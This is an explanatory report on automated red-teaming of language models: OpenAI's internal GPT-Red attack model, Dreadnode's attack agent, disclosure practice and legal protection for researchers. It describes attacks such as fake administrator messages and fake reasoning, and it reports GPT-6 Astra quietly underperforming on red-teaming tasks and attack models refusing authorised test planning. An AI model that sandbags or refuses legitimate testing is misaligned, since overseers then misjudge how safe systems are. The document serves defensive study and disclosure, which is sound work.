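OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that attackers cannot get the malicious abilities GPT-Red was trained to have. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI's announcement does not use that wording and gives only the narrower reason of keeping those abilities from attackers.

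The results support some caution. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper also describes it as easy to steer with a few examples or some general advice. OpenAI steers it this way to explore variations of attacks that people have found, and a criminal with access could do the same.

OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that copying GPT-Red would not be easy. They had worked on it for more than a year with the computing resources of a very rich company. If they are right, publishing the method gives away much less than publishing the model. But computation may become cheaper, and the smaller attack models from Padmakumar's and Bullwinkel's teams show that a useful attacker does not require OpenAI's resources.

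Keeping the model internal does not keep its discoveries secret either. After the magazine published its article, researchers with no connection to OpenAI reported that they had devised a very similar fake-reasoning attack at about the same time. Their attack was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge their work. Since outsiders found the attack without GPT-Red, withholding the model delays such discoveries at best.

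Because of the restriction, outsiders cannot run GPT-Red to check its reported success rates or find out which weaknesses it tends to miss. The published sample attacks show what it can write, but not how often it succeeds. Developers of other models cannot train against it, and a shop whose assistant runs on one of those models cannot test with it.

The test on the office vending machine suggests a compromise. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against an agent that another company, Andon Labs, had built, and then disclosed the flaws, so Andon Labs benefited without needing a copy of the attack model. OpenAI could test other companies' agents in the same way. It could also let independent evaluators choose targets and goals while the model stays on OpenAI's computers, which would let them check OpenAI's claims.

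The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that even this careful disclosure came while new safeguards for the vending machine were still in testing. The paper describes the trick in general terms, as a message faked to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. Publishing before the safeguards were ready mattered little when the likely loss was some underpriced goods, but it would be much harder to justify for an agent that moves money between bank accounts.

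### The Dreadnode case

In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode took a very different approach to disclosure when it published *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). The paper describes an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from an operator's plain-language description of a goal. The agent can choose from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It combines existing techniques and does not need a specially trained attack model, but publishing it raises the same questions.

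The team tested it on Llama Scout, an open Meta model from April 2025. One operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so it may have counted some failed attacks as successes. The result is also weak evidence about newer and larger models.

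The paper printed harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication, and that the work was mainly for awareness and research demonstration. He had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

Dheekonda also argued that the attack techniques were already public, and that the agent mainly changes how easily and how often people can use them. He acknowledged that this applies to attackers too, who no longer need to write their own scripts. His argument is a reasonable defence of releasing the tool, but not of printing the replies. Readers could have judged the findings from a description of each goal, the score and a shortened reply, and the details left out would mainly have helped someone who wanted to use them.

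Warning Meta would have achieved less than warning the operator of an online service, because Meta cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Meta could still have checked the results, advised people who use the model and tested its later models for the same weaknesses.

### Models that refuse or hold back

Safety training can also interfere with legitimate testing. Dheekonda said that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused to plan a test because the model behind it misclassified the operator's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training declined to help with sensitive subjects such as self-harm, so the team used a different model for the Llama Scout study. The provider's filter caused a similar problem when it stopped garak's test of Cohere.

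A tester can see an open refusal, but quiet underperformance is harder to notice. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an attack model deliberately writes weak prompts, the target looks safer than it is.

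The kettle shop could check for this by first running its attack model against a copy of the assistant with the instruction about Birchway removed. If the attack model rarely gets a recommendation even there, a low success rate against the real assistant means little. The check would not catch an attack model that performs below its ability only on harder targets, so the shop should also compare the model's results with those of another attack model or a person.

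These problems are a reason to give approved testers access to models that won't refuse this work. Otherwise, testers have to use whichever model will do it, even if it is a weaker attacker or an unreliable judge.

### Controls for a testing team

Testing should start with permission. Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak, like Metasploit, can affect live systems, and that people should use it only with proper authorisation. The kettle shop owns the assistant but rents the model, so it may need permission from two parties. An agreement with the provider could name the accounts the shop will use, the dates of the tests and the kinds of failure it will look for.

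The shop should run most of its tests on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented customers and an order system that sends nothing to suppliers. OpenAI similarly used simulated private data in GPT-Red's training. A copy may behave differently from the live system, so a short live test can still be useful if everyone affected has agreed to it.

The hit log needs its own protection. garak lets users upload some or all of their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive. Someone should read the entries before uploading them, because false hits would mislead other people and real ones could contain working attacks or private information.

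Few people need the whole log. The shop could give developers a few examples of each weakness and restrict the full log to the people retraining the attack model. It could also store harmful replies separately from the prompts, and delete those replies once it has confirmed that the weakness is fixed. It should keep the prompts for longer, because an update to the model may bring an old weakness back.

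Providers can watch for accounts that send thousands of similar attacks. However, Help Net Security points out that automated testing looks much like an automated attack, and that tools for detecting it are still poorly developed. The text of a prompt does not show whether its sender has permission. Registering test accounts in advance would help the provider distinguish testers from attackers and avoid suspending legitimate testers. No provider can monitor attacks on a model that someone has downloaded.

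Before publishing a serious weakness, a team should send the developer an example that reproduces it and agree on a publication date. It should also try the attack on other models and warn their developers if it works. If a full repair will take months, the team could describe the weakness without the working prompt, so that operators can add safeguards in the meantime.

Researchers have not agreed on a disclosure procedure. Longpre and colleagues found different views on whether to notify companies in advance and whether to publish findings, methods or prompts at all. Some researchers respond by sharing their results only with close contacts, which delays disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce.

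### Legal duties and protection for researchers

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not require them to give outsiders their attack models or hit logs, so a company could use an internal model like GPT-Red as part of this testing and keep it private. The duty does not apply to a business that only uses one of these general-purpose models, like the kettle shop.

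Outside researchers have much less certainty. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and researchers also feared lawsuits. Some studied milder risks instead of the more serious ones. A policy brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that none of the seven developers it covered offered comprehensive protection.

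Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent access. The company chooses who takes part, and people with contacts there seem to have a better chance. Longpre and colleagues instead propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve the accounts, so that the company could not favour friendly researchers. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

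CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The department's definition of such research requires testers to avoid harming people and to use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy was designed for security flaws, and a chatbot's insults or recommendations of a competitor's product may not count as such flaws. Longpre and colleagues therefore extend the definition to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

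HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It gives organisations standard wording to authorise good-faith tests and offer legal protection to the people who run them. The framework is voluntary, so a researcher still has to check whether the company behind a model has adopted it.

When a provider lets a researcher train an attack model by testing its model, the two should also agree on who may keep the hit log and the attack model afterwards, and on what they may publish. Permission to test the target does not cover these questions, so a researcher could follow every rule while querying it and then release a model that helps others attack it.
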